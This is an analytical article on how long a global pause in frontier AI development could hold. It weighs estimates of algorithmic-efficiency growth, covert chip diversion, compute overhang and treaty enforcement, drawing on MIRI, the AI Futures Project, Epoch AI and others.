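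This branch also has fewer chips than the authors' central estimate of what China could divert. Their 80 percent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute for a competent diversion that begins a year before the agreement and leaves the United States without unambiguous evidence. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents if the total is 200 million. The median was 1.5 million when the scenario came out, before any allowance for later detection. By the same rule, three times as many chips would give the project about 55 percent more research effort. If its progress rose in proportion, it would need about nine years instead of 14 and could finish just before 2040.

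The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives a less precise figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He reports the project's calculation that a covert effort with 1.5 percent of the world's compute, or about 3 million chips, would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. He expects it would take longer, perhaps a few decades, before anyone could train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns.

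Both estimates assume that today's chips and algorithms are still far from superintelligence. In the earlier worked example, 100,000 H100-equivalents were enough to start a dangerous training run immediately. In the AI Futures Project's account, a project with five times as many would still need years of research, because no run of that size would yield superintelligence with the methods known in 2030. The two calculations differ mainly in where they set the danger threshold, and they assume nearly the same rate of algorithmic improvement.

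The authors think covert projects are much more worrying if the agreement begins after the Automated Coder arrives, because a hidden project could then start with AI systems that already do much of the research. They would prefer governments to act before 2029. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, Larsen (2026) says the team still has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. Its members also had different intuitions about covert projects, which Larsen names as an area where more work could greatly improve the estimates.

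### The authors' view of a full shutdown

*AI 2040* also describes a real halt, called Plan S, in which governments stop frontier development indefinitely, track most AI chips and ban research into better algorithms. According to Hamamoto, progress in this branch is at least ten times slower than before. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might turn out better than Plan A, but still prefers Plan A because it expects even a well-run shutdown to collapse into a new race within about a decade.

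In discussion after publication, one person who had worked on Plan A favoured a version that restricts the supply of chips but lets algorithms improve, and thought that this alone would buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. In another exchange, about dismantling the chip industry altogether, a member of the team imagined a covert project with 100,000 GPUs that improves its algorithms ten- to a hundredfold between 2030 and 2040 and is then a few years away from fully automating AI research. The team member offered this as an illustration and did not think the outcome was obvious. The scenario implies algorithmic progress of 1.3× to 1.6× a year, close to the 1.5× limit that would let a halt hold for 20 years against a small actor in the earlier example.

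Plan A is less optimistic about politics. It estimates a 48 percent chance that its agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6 percent a year, and the agreement would have a 60 percent chance of failing within the 14 years that the scenario's covert project needs.

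## The view that a halt fails within months or a few years

Sceptics expect a halt to fail sooner than MIRI or the AI Futures Project does, or to leave the world in more danger when it ends. Their combined argument is that governments can count chips but not ideas, so algorithms would keep improving until a small cluster could do what once took a data centre. Governments would then have to police ever smaller computers, and sooner or later one government would refuse or cheat. The first to break out of the halt could use all the methods, and perhaps all the chips, accumulated during it. Governments could foresee this, so each would have a reason to break out before its rivals.

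The parts of this case come from different people, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse.

### Algorithms that improve 20-fold or more a year

The arithmetic argument rests only on the formula and a high value of *a*. In the earlier example, the small actor closes its 5,000-fold gap in 2.8 years at 20× a year and 2.1 years at 60×, because the compute needed halves every two to three months.

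Both rates come from Aaron Scher's MIRI study of catch-up progress. Scher gives an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×, which corresponds to holding times from 12.3 years down to 1.6 years in the example. The study does not discuss the implications for governance. The conclusion that a halt would soon fail appears mostly in online debates about pausing AI.

Sceptics add that research is harder to police than chips. If algorithms became 20× more efficient each year, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to a single gaming card within about 18 months to keep those clusters equally harmless. They could restrict research instead, but much of it needs only a few chips. A cap on compute also gives people more reason to find methods that need less of it, so the halt itself could raise *a*.

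This argument predicts a short halt. It does not imply a sudden end, since the danger would spread gradually to smaller and smaller clusters.

A shortage of chips for experiments would not change the result much. With the gradual slowdown that the AI Futures Project expects from a freeze, the halt at 60× would last 2.9 years instead of 2.1.

The greater weakness is that the high rates measure catch-up progress. Developers catch up quickly partly because they can train on a stronger model's output and know the goal is reachable. During a successful halt, nobody would have built the dangerous model, so a small actor could not train on its output. The high rates apply better if a dangerous model already exists when the halt begins.

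Past progress may also have depended on growing training runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, discusses a 2025 paper that attributes most of the apparent progress in the first stage of training to a handful of methods whose compute savings grow with the size of the run. A small actor with fixed chips would gain much less from these methods.

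### Davidson's "dry tinder" argument

Tom Davidson's objection to Plan A concerns what happens when the pause ends. Plan A would hold software back from about 2030 while the world kept building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with flammable structures. The fire is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more chips.

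Davidson takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project. In its scenario, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly after 2034. Compute reaches about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. The project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

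The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a lower figure, the project's estimate that ten times as much experiment compute currently multiplies research effort by 2.5.

| When the agreement breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion if tenfold compute makes it 5 times faster | Length if tenfold compute makes it 2.5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1 year | 1 year |
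| 2033 | 100× | 15 days | 58 days |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 14 hours | 9 days |

Davidson warns that a single secret project could have superintelligence within a week. That becomes possible around mid-2033 at the fivefold rate, but at the lower rate the project would still need more than a week in 2040. The fivefold rate is plausible once AI systems do the research, because extra chips can then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. But nobody has tested either rate over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

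Unused algorithms would also accumulate. Research under Plan A is public, and an international consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use, so a defector could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once. The number of potential defectors would grow each year through the 2030s, as more companies and countries acquired enough compute and software for a rapid intelligence explosion.

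In the formula, Plan A raises *h* to about 5 in its first years, while the published but forbidden algorithms keep lowering the compute that a defector would need. The resulting holding time means little, because members of the agreement could soon have enough compute for a dangerous run and would hold back only by choice. Davidson gives no date for a breakdown, but the argument implies that the halt would end dangerously, and possibly early, because a government that feared a rival's week-long explosion would be tempted to start its own first.

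How much this matters depends on the risk without a pause. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, a faster one could hardly be worse. Davidson contrasts this with a world in which the risk was 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion. There, the extra chips could cause one.

### The threat to destroy a defector's data centres

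Plan A proposes to address this danger through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If one side cheated, the other would withhold permission and destroy the cheater's data centres.

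Davidson doubts that this threat would work in time. Detection might take several days, and by then the explosion could be over, or the defector could have copied its model and methods elsewhere. A defector could also disable the shutdown mechanism in advance and send troops to defend the buildings. If Europe were a third AI power, with some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country could stop it alone.

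Davidson's main worry is that governments would choose not to carry out the threat. The victim of a violation would lose its own data centres too. To stop the defector from rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because in the scenario it has more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040 but only a tenth as much in the protected reserves that would survive. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval, which would remove the delay but also the chance to correct a false alarm.

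### Freezing chips instead of algorithms

The dry-tinder argument applies to pauses that let compute grow. The AI Futures Project accepts that a variant of Plan A could avoid the problem by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and says this variant would be easier to enforce. Plan A limits algorithms and lets compute grow in order to keep better algorithms away from covert projects.

Davidson leans towards the same alternative, a ban on new chips and chip factories combined with slow, deliberate progress in software. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, whereas destroying valuable data centres would be politically very hard. Davidson sees two drawbacks. Larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people cannot read, and hidden projects could obtain the new software. Developers could reduce the second problem by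 tightening security, favouring methods that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on other chips. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall.

However, the arithmetic argument applies again under a freeze on chips alone. If algorithms keep improving at 20× a year and leak to outsiders, a small actor would reach the threshold in the example within five years. MIRI's draft would restrict both chips and research, so it avoids choosing between them if governments can enforce the research ban.

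Even a halt with no new chips could end abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends or fails suddenly and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been, rather than progressing at their old rate. Under MIRI's draft, owners would keep their chips and could use them for training if the agreement collapsed, though there would be far fewer chips than under Plan A. Faster catch-up would leave researchers less time to examine each system and correct its faults. For this reason, an older essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, considered a pause harmful if it made sudden jumps more likely.

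### Countries outside the halt

Some critics think a halt would fail before algorithms or chips had time to accumulate, because it would not cover everyone. In *Press Play To Continue*, a spring 2026 essay on AI policy, Leicht argues that one country outside the treaty would be enough to make the halt fail, because investment and skilled people would move there and it would become a haven for AI computing. In the formula, this raises *C*, the compute available outside the halt.

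Leicht thinks that a halt by the United States alone is the most likely kind. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had just introduced a bill to stop the building of data centres. Congress could pass such a law much faster than diplomats could negotiate a treaty, and politicians facing an election would have little reason to wait. Leicht gives no figure for how long a unilateral halt would last, but MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which suggests that the halt's benefit could disappear within a year.

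The bill would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to any country without comparable protections, according to a reader's comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to the essay. Leicht objects that supply chains would move over time and that the ban would not affect chips already abroad. A country with few chips would still need time to build up its supply, so export controls could delay the halt's failure even if they did not prevent it.

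Leicht also argues that the world would be in a worse position when the halt ended than it is now. New methods currently need nearly all the available compute, so there is little unused capacity for a sudden jump. Several private companies share the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. Perhaps none of this would still be true when development resumed. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* answers that a pause is a way to gain time and improve the situation, and that spare compute matters little compared with the acceleration that automated research will bring.

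Leicht concedes that the essay did not fully develop this point. He expects a pause to hurt companies that depend on large data centres and to push developers to look for other ways to build advanced AI, including ways that inspectors would miss. A method that needed far less compute would lower *D*, the danger threshold. This part of the argument predicts a dangerous end to the halt, but it rests on judgements about politics and investment that no one has modelled.

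By November 2026 Leicht was more open to slowing AI down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume from a worse position, but supports preparing ways to control the pace of development. Leicht warns that companies could fairly easily game limits on inputs such as compute.

### Amodei's objection and the reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants slower progress but rejects a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason bears directly on how long a halt would hold. Like Leicht's argument, it concerns *C*, and it implies that a halt would be short and end with a rival ahead.

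Anthropic has also argued that compliance would be hard to check. In a 2026 report quoted in an article from the National University of Singapore, it said that AI training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It added that countries would have an enormous incentive to cheat quietly, because whoever continued could inherit the lead. The claim about concealment is more convincing for small clusters than for the largest data centres. Anthropic does not regard the problem as insoluble. In a June 2026 statement quoted in *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026), it said that the world should have the option of a temporary pause and promised to help build the means of verification.

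The disagreement is partly about how much time the world needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies for the AI Futures Project that many years are necessary. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a slowdown within the United States would not be enough.

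The project estimates that most milder measures would gain little time. Amodei proposes a waiting period before companies may use a new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The company has also delayed training its next model by six weeks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the stronger measure in the last row, a cap on the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable.

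| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year | The intelligence explosion |

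Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up Plan A or MIRI's agreement. Lifland would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. In that case, the first pause would last only as long as the negotiations.

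## How fast better algorithms cut the cost of training

Published estimates of *a*, the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, run from about 1.6× to 60×. In the earlier example, where a small actor has a 5,000th of the compute it needs for a dangerous run, the actor could do the run after 18 years at the low estimate and after two at the high one. Researchers use different methods and study different periods, and they disagree about whether to count progress from copying stronger models, which a halt would eventually end.

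### How researchers measure it

Most researchers also count gains from better training data as algorithmic progress. Measuring this progress requires each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and tests soon become too easy to compare new models. Anson Ho's survey of the field for Epoch AI describes two ways to work with the limited data. One is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them. Each line may rest on a handful of models, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies progress of more than 200 million-fold a year.

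The other way is to fit an equation that relates capability to compute and time across many models. This uses more of the data but gives a wrong answer if the equation is wrong. Some researchers instead train models with old and new methods and compare the results. These experiments show which inventions mattered, but researchers can usually afford them only for small models.

### The estimates near 3× a year

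The standard figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and others. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. They let size and text count for more each year, and fitted the equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most authors round to 3. With updated data, the interval widens to 1.5× to 64× a year.

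The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its data end before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also assumes that all developers at a given date are equally skilled. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. The estimate is still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for its range of 2× to 6× a year.

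Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also estimate about 3× a year, but from prices. They collected the lowest prices for using language models between April 2024 and November 2025 and calculated what each model cost to run on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5× to 10× a year. Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To exclude competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year.

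This figure describes the cost of running a finished model, but how long a halt could hold depends on the cost of training one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the two 3× figures agree only by coincidence. He attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. A commenter objected that distillation should give only a one-time gain. Byrnes replied that a better large model produces a better small one, even if the small one stays the same size, so small models keep improving as long as large ones do. If Byrnes is right, a halt on new large models would stop much of the fall in running costs.

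### What experiments find

Experiments give lower rates. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a team led by Hans Gundlach retrained old model designs with and without later inventions and extrapolated the differences to large training runs. By Tadepalli's account, the inventions of 2012 to 2023 together produced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run account for a factor of 2,700, and all other changes for a factor of 2.6. The switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

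Epoch AI converts these results to an efficiency gain of 2.23× a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. Small runs gained much less, perhaps 20-fold over the whole period at 10^16 FLOP. The largest experiments behind these results used 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for large runs depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

Gundlach's later paper, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), uses a public contest in which programmers train a small language model to a fixed accuracy on eight H100s as fast as they can. It estimates progress since 2019, when OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model of similar size. With data and model size fixed, the compute needed to reach that accuracy fell 1.6× a year. Including better selection and use of training text raises the estimate to about 2.2× a year. Some of the techniques may work only on small models, and the contest misses any that help only large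 ones.

Byrnes uses the nanochat project as a rough check. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning methods for 5 and engineering for 2.5. The factors other than hardware multiply to 100, or 1.9× a year.

These low rates leave out many methods. Another of Byrnes's commenters listed more than a dozen in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team had not tested. A member of the team replied that their study stopped in 2023 and that several of the later methods were important. The experiments also don't cover the training that turned language models into reasoning models.

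Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, combines several of these sources in the latest estimate, a weighted average of 2.5× a year with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Half the weight goes to the fall in running costs. The rest is split equally among the 2024 pre-training figure, the small part of Gundlach's gains that does not depend on scale, and a study of image recognition. Tadepalli wanted to know how cheaply AI systems could do research once trained, so the average gives running costs the most weight and is only indirect evidence about training.

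### Scher's estimate of 16× to 60×

Scher's study for MIRI, published in December 2025, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis, whose index averages ten tests. Scher set score levels five points apart, picked out each model that reached a level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through these models.

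The lines gave rates from 2× to 30,000× a year. Scher weighted the levels by judgement, giving more weight to those with many record-holders and none to the highest four, which had too few. The weighted mean was 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×, and the median was 16×. Other ways of selecting the models mostly gave rates between 10× and 100× a year.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with 7.8×10^23 FLOP, an eleventh as much. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of more than 45 a year.

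Scher forecast 20× for the following year, lower than the weighted mean, because earlier studies and the slower fall in running costs suggested lower rates.

### Objections to the high figures

One critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 explained most of the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute, so later models could match them with much less compute even if algorithms had improved little. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the mean fell only to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the wide spread of results showed the method was unreliable. Errors in the compute figures can also inflate the estimate, because a model whose compute is underestimated looks like a record-holder and steepens the trend line. Before Scher corrected several such errors, the analysis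 gave rates as high as 200×.

The tests may also overstate the abilities of recent models. Developers increasingly train for well-known tests, and test questions end up in training data. Scher accepted both as important limitations. The index also gives weight to tasks such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Scher considers this reasonable, because people want to know how cheaply they can get the abilities they now use. Epoch AI would lower the fast estimates only slightly to account for training aimed at tests, because some of what models learn from it carries over to other work.

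Newer models also use more computing when they run. In the Alibaba comparison, the newer model wrote about seven times as much text to complete the tests, which offset some of the saving in training. Scher replied that running costs are usually small compared with what a malicious actor can spend, and cited a paper in which AI systems produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic answered that these costs matter for the hardest tasks AI can usefully do. The extra computing would limit a small actor under a halt more than most, since it would have to run its model on the same few chips it used for training.

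The deepest disagreement is over distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from an existing one (the teacher). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3 percent of the training compute. The usual accounting includes only the student's compute, not the teacher's. Scher keeps distilled models in the data because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, and because outsiders often cannot tell which models are distilled.

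Scher's choice makes sense for measuring how fast followers catch up, and the two sides ended up fairly close on that question. The critic agreed that 3× was too low and made a forecast for one capability level that implied a fall of about 13× in a year, compared with Scher's 20×.

### Estimates that leave distilled models out

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure progress without distillation. They used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, and described each model's position on it as

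capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because Meta trained each generation at several sizes with the same methods. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, leaving out those known to be distilled, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

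When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the rate was 9×. The result depends heavily on *k*, and ranges from 4× using only the Llama 2 models to 20× using only Llama 3.1. Scher objects that the calculation rests on only twelve Llama models. Ho and colleagues got a median of about 10× when they drew lines through record-holders, much as Scher did, but they considered that method less reliable.

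Epoch AI's best guess of 10× comes from Ho's 2026 survey and covers all stages of training. It is higher than the older estimates of 3× partly because they miss most of post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some tests.

Ho doubts that new algorithms explain all of this improvement. About six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a steady 10× gain a year would make the later model a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that better data, including text written by other models, explains much of the difference, and that a few old inventions became more useful as training runs grew. If the gains depend on larger training runs, they might slow once compute stops growing.

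### Which rate fits a halt

Barnett cites 3× to 60× as the range of estimates that governments would have to plan for. The table applies the main estimates to the 5,000-fold example, assuming no hardware growth.

| Estimate | What it covers | Progress per year | Range | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | Small models, fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | Not given | 18 years |
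| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Retrained designs, 2012–2023 | 2.2× | Not given | 11 years |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 9.3 years |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 7.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running costs, 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.5× to 6.8× on the science test | 7.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, known distilled models left out | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.8 years |
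| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.7 years |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | Not given | 3.1 years |
| Scher, forecast | Catch-up, following year | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.8 years |
| Scher, weighted mean | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | Not given | 2.1 years |

Scher's figures measure catch-up with existing models, but the small actor in the example wants a capability that no model has reached. It therefore depends on frontier progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a new capability. Nobody can observe this fall directly, because that would require knowing how much compute older methods would have needed for a result they never achieved. Researchers estimate it by extrapolating from models of different sizes, as Ho and colleagues did with Llama.

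Distillation helps developers catch up with the frontier much more than it helps advance the frontier. As Epoch AI points out, if developers have trained models only up to 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce those models' abilities with less compute, but it does not make a 10^25 FLOP run more capable than before. After a halt began, followers would therefore continue to advance quickly until they had matched the last frontier models and had no stronger model to learn from. That might take about a year, judging by Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which finds that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less.

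A small actor would still start with every published method and all released weights, and could use the released models to write training data or as a starting point for further training. These would give it a head start without raising the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. If they cut the compute needed for a dangerous run tenfold, the gap would shrink from 5,000-fold to 500-fold, and the holding time would fall from 7.8 to 5.7 years at 3× a year, or from 4.8 to 3.5 years at 6× a year.

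Released models might help more than this in subjects where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. A model can attempt many problems and learn from its correct solutions, so it can improve without a stronger model to learn from. One of Byrnes's commenters gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. These gains would continue during a halt if researchers had enough compute.

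However, a small actor would miss some of the progress that large companies make. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training data, including exercises for models to practise on, and outsiders cannot use that data unless somebody releases or steals it. Companies also keep many of their methods secret.

The most suitable range for a halt that does not restrict research is therefore about 3× to 10× a year. Before counting any head start, the halt would hold for 7.8 years at the lower rate and 3.7 years at the higher one. The lower rate leaves out most post-training, and the higher one probably includes some distillation. A small actor that relies on published work would probably be in the lower half of the range, while a state that can steal methods and hire experts would probably be nearer the top. These rates come from years when compute grew rapidly and humans did most of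 the research, and both conditions could change.

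## Whether algorithms keep improving when compute stops growing

AI companies roughly tripled their computing power every year while researchers were measuring these rates. A halt would end that growth, which could slow algorithmic progress in two ways. Researchers use compute to test ideas, so a fixed supply of chips may limit what they discover. Some of the most valuable methods also save a lot of compute only in large training runs, so they are less useful to anyone who can't train at that size.

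### Research on a fixed budget

Economists often describe research with a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. The usual version for AI algorithms, adapted from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones, is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *E*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed for a fixed capability. A 5,000-fold rise in *A* closes the small actor's gap in the earlier example.
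- *E* is research input, such as compute for experiments, and *k* is a constant.
- *λ* is the extent to which more input speeds up discovery. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, which Tadepalli calls "stepping on toes".
- *β* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, a constant research input produces steady exponential progress.

If *E* stops growing and *A* starts at 1, the solution is

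*A* = (1 + *βg*₀*t*)^(1/*β*)

where *g*₀ is the growth rate of *A* when the halt begins. For progress of 3× a year, *g*₀ is ln 3, or 1.1. After *t* years, the growth rate has fallen to 1/(1 + *βg*₀*t*) of its starting value.

| *β* | Growth rate halves after | Efficiency gain in ten years | Time to a 5,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 59,000-fold | 7.8 years |
| 0.2 | 4.6 years | 330-fold | 20 years |
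| 0.5 | 1.8 years | 42-fold | 127 years |
| 1 | 0.9 years | 12-fold | 4,550 years |

Even a small *β* more than doubles the holding time, and a *β* of 1 makes the halt practically permanent. The equation does not account for a new paradigm that makes ideas easy to find again, so the figures in centuries are not forecasts.

When inputs and algorithms both grow steadily, algorithms grow *λ*/*β* times as fast as inputs, so historical data give only this ratio and not *β* itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the ratio at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each grew about 3× a year. But a ratio of 1 is consistent with a holding time of 20 years, if both exponents are 0.2, or 4,550 years, if both are 1.

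An estimate of *λ* would narrow this range. The AI Futures Project's survey figure, that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort 2.5-fold, implies a *λ* of about 0.4. With labour included, its figures imply that research effort (*E*^*λ* in the equation) was growing about 1.6× a year. If algorithms were improving steadily before the halt, *βg*₀ equals *r*, the growth rate of research effort, and the formula becomes

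holding time = (e^(*rT*) − 1) / *r*

where *T* is the holding time if progress never slowed. The table applies this to the small actor.

| Algorithmic progress before the halt | Holding time if progress never slowed | If research effort had grown 1.6× a year | If research effort had grown 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 7.8 years | 82 years | 4,550 years |
| 10× a year | 3.7 years | 10 years | 52 years |
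| 20× a year | 2.8 years | 6 years | 20 years |

The dispute over past rates of algorithmic progress therefore matters even more than it did in the simple formula. If the same inputs improved algorithms 20× a year instead of 3×, ideas were not getting harder to find very quickly, and freezing the inputs would slow research less. If effort was growing 1.6× a year, the estimate of how long a halt could hold is six years at the 20× rate and 82 years at the 3× rate.

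These figures hold every research input constant, including labour. At 3× a year, the earlier calculation for a compute freeze gave 18 years instead of 82 because it let labour keep growing. Human labour could not grow for that long, because at 1.5× a year the research workforce would be almost 1,500 times larger after 18 years. The shorter estimate therefore makes sense only if AI systems do much of the research.

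A halt could also take away chips researchers already have, not just deny them new ones. A 90 percent cut in experiment compute is expected to slow algorithmic progress 2.5-fold. If effort had been growing 1.6× a year and algorithms improving 10× a year before the halt, that slowdown would extend the holding time from 10 years to about 25.

### Whether capability has followed compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the same production function to forecast the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation group METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

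Whitfill and his co-authors assume that task length depends on effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) and that experiment compute is the only research input. Algorithmic efficiency then settles into growing at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experiment compute. If companies also divide their chips between experiments and training in fixed proportions, the growth rate of effective compute is proportional to that of total compute. Task length and compute have both grown at constant rates, so a 1 percent rise in effective compute must always have lengthened tasks by a fixed percentage. The growth rate of task length is therefore proportional to that of total compute, so if compute grows half as fast, task length does too.

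This theory predicts a straight line when task length is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for models built with different algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes trained by the same methods. They inferred most of the task lengths from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, or 95 percent after they corrected for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. Task length rose about 2.8-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider the test decisive.

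The test also supports only half of the argument, the link between training compute and capability. The models in each family share the same algorithms, so the test can't show whether researchers need more compute to find better algorithms. The claim that they do is an assumption, and it is the part of the argument that matters for a small actor whose training compute is fixed.

Under OpenAI's spending plans, compute grows more slowly after about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays AI's ability to do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and the delay is seven years if the AI must succeed 80 percent of the time. A halt would be a much larger change. The proportional rule implies that algorithmic progress eventually stops when compute stops growing, though under the production function it would fade over years.

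Adding human researchers to the model changes the results little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving the growth of compute slows growth in task length by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. But Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the main constraint, which excludes a software intelligence explosion by assumption. They say their forecasts would fail once AI systems could accelerate research without more chips.

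### Methods that pay off in large training runs

The best evidence that a method's value can depend on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared transformers with the older LSTM design at a range of small sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The amount by which prediction error exceeded the minimum possible fell in proportion to compute^−0.067 for LSTMs and compute^−0.093 for transformers.

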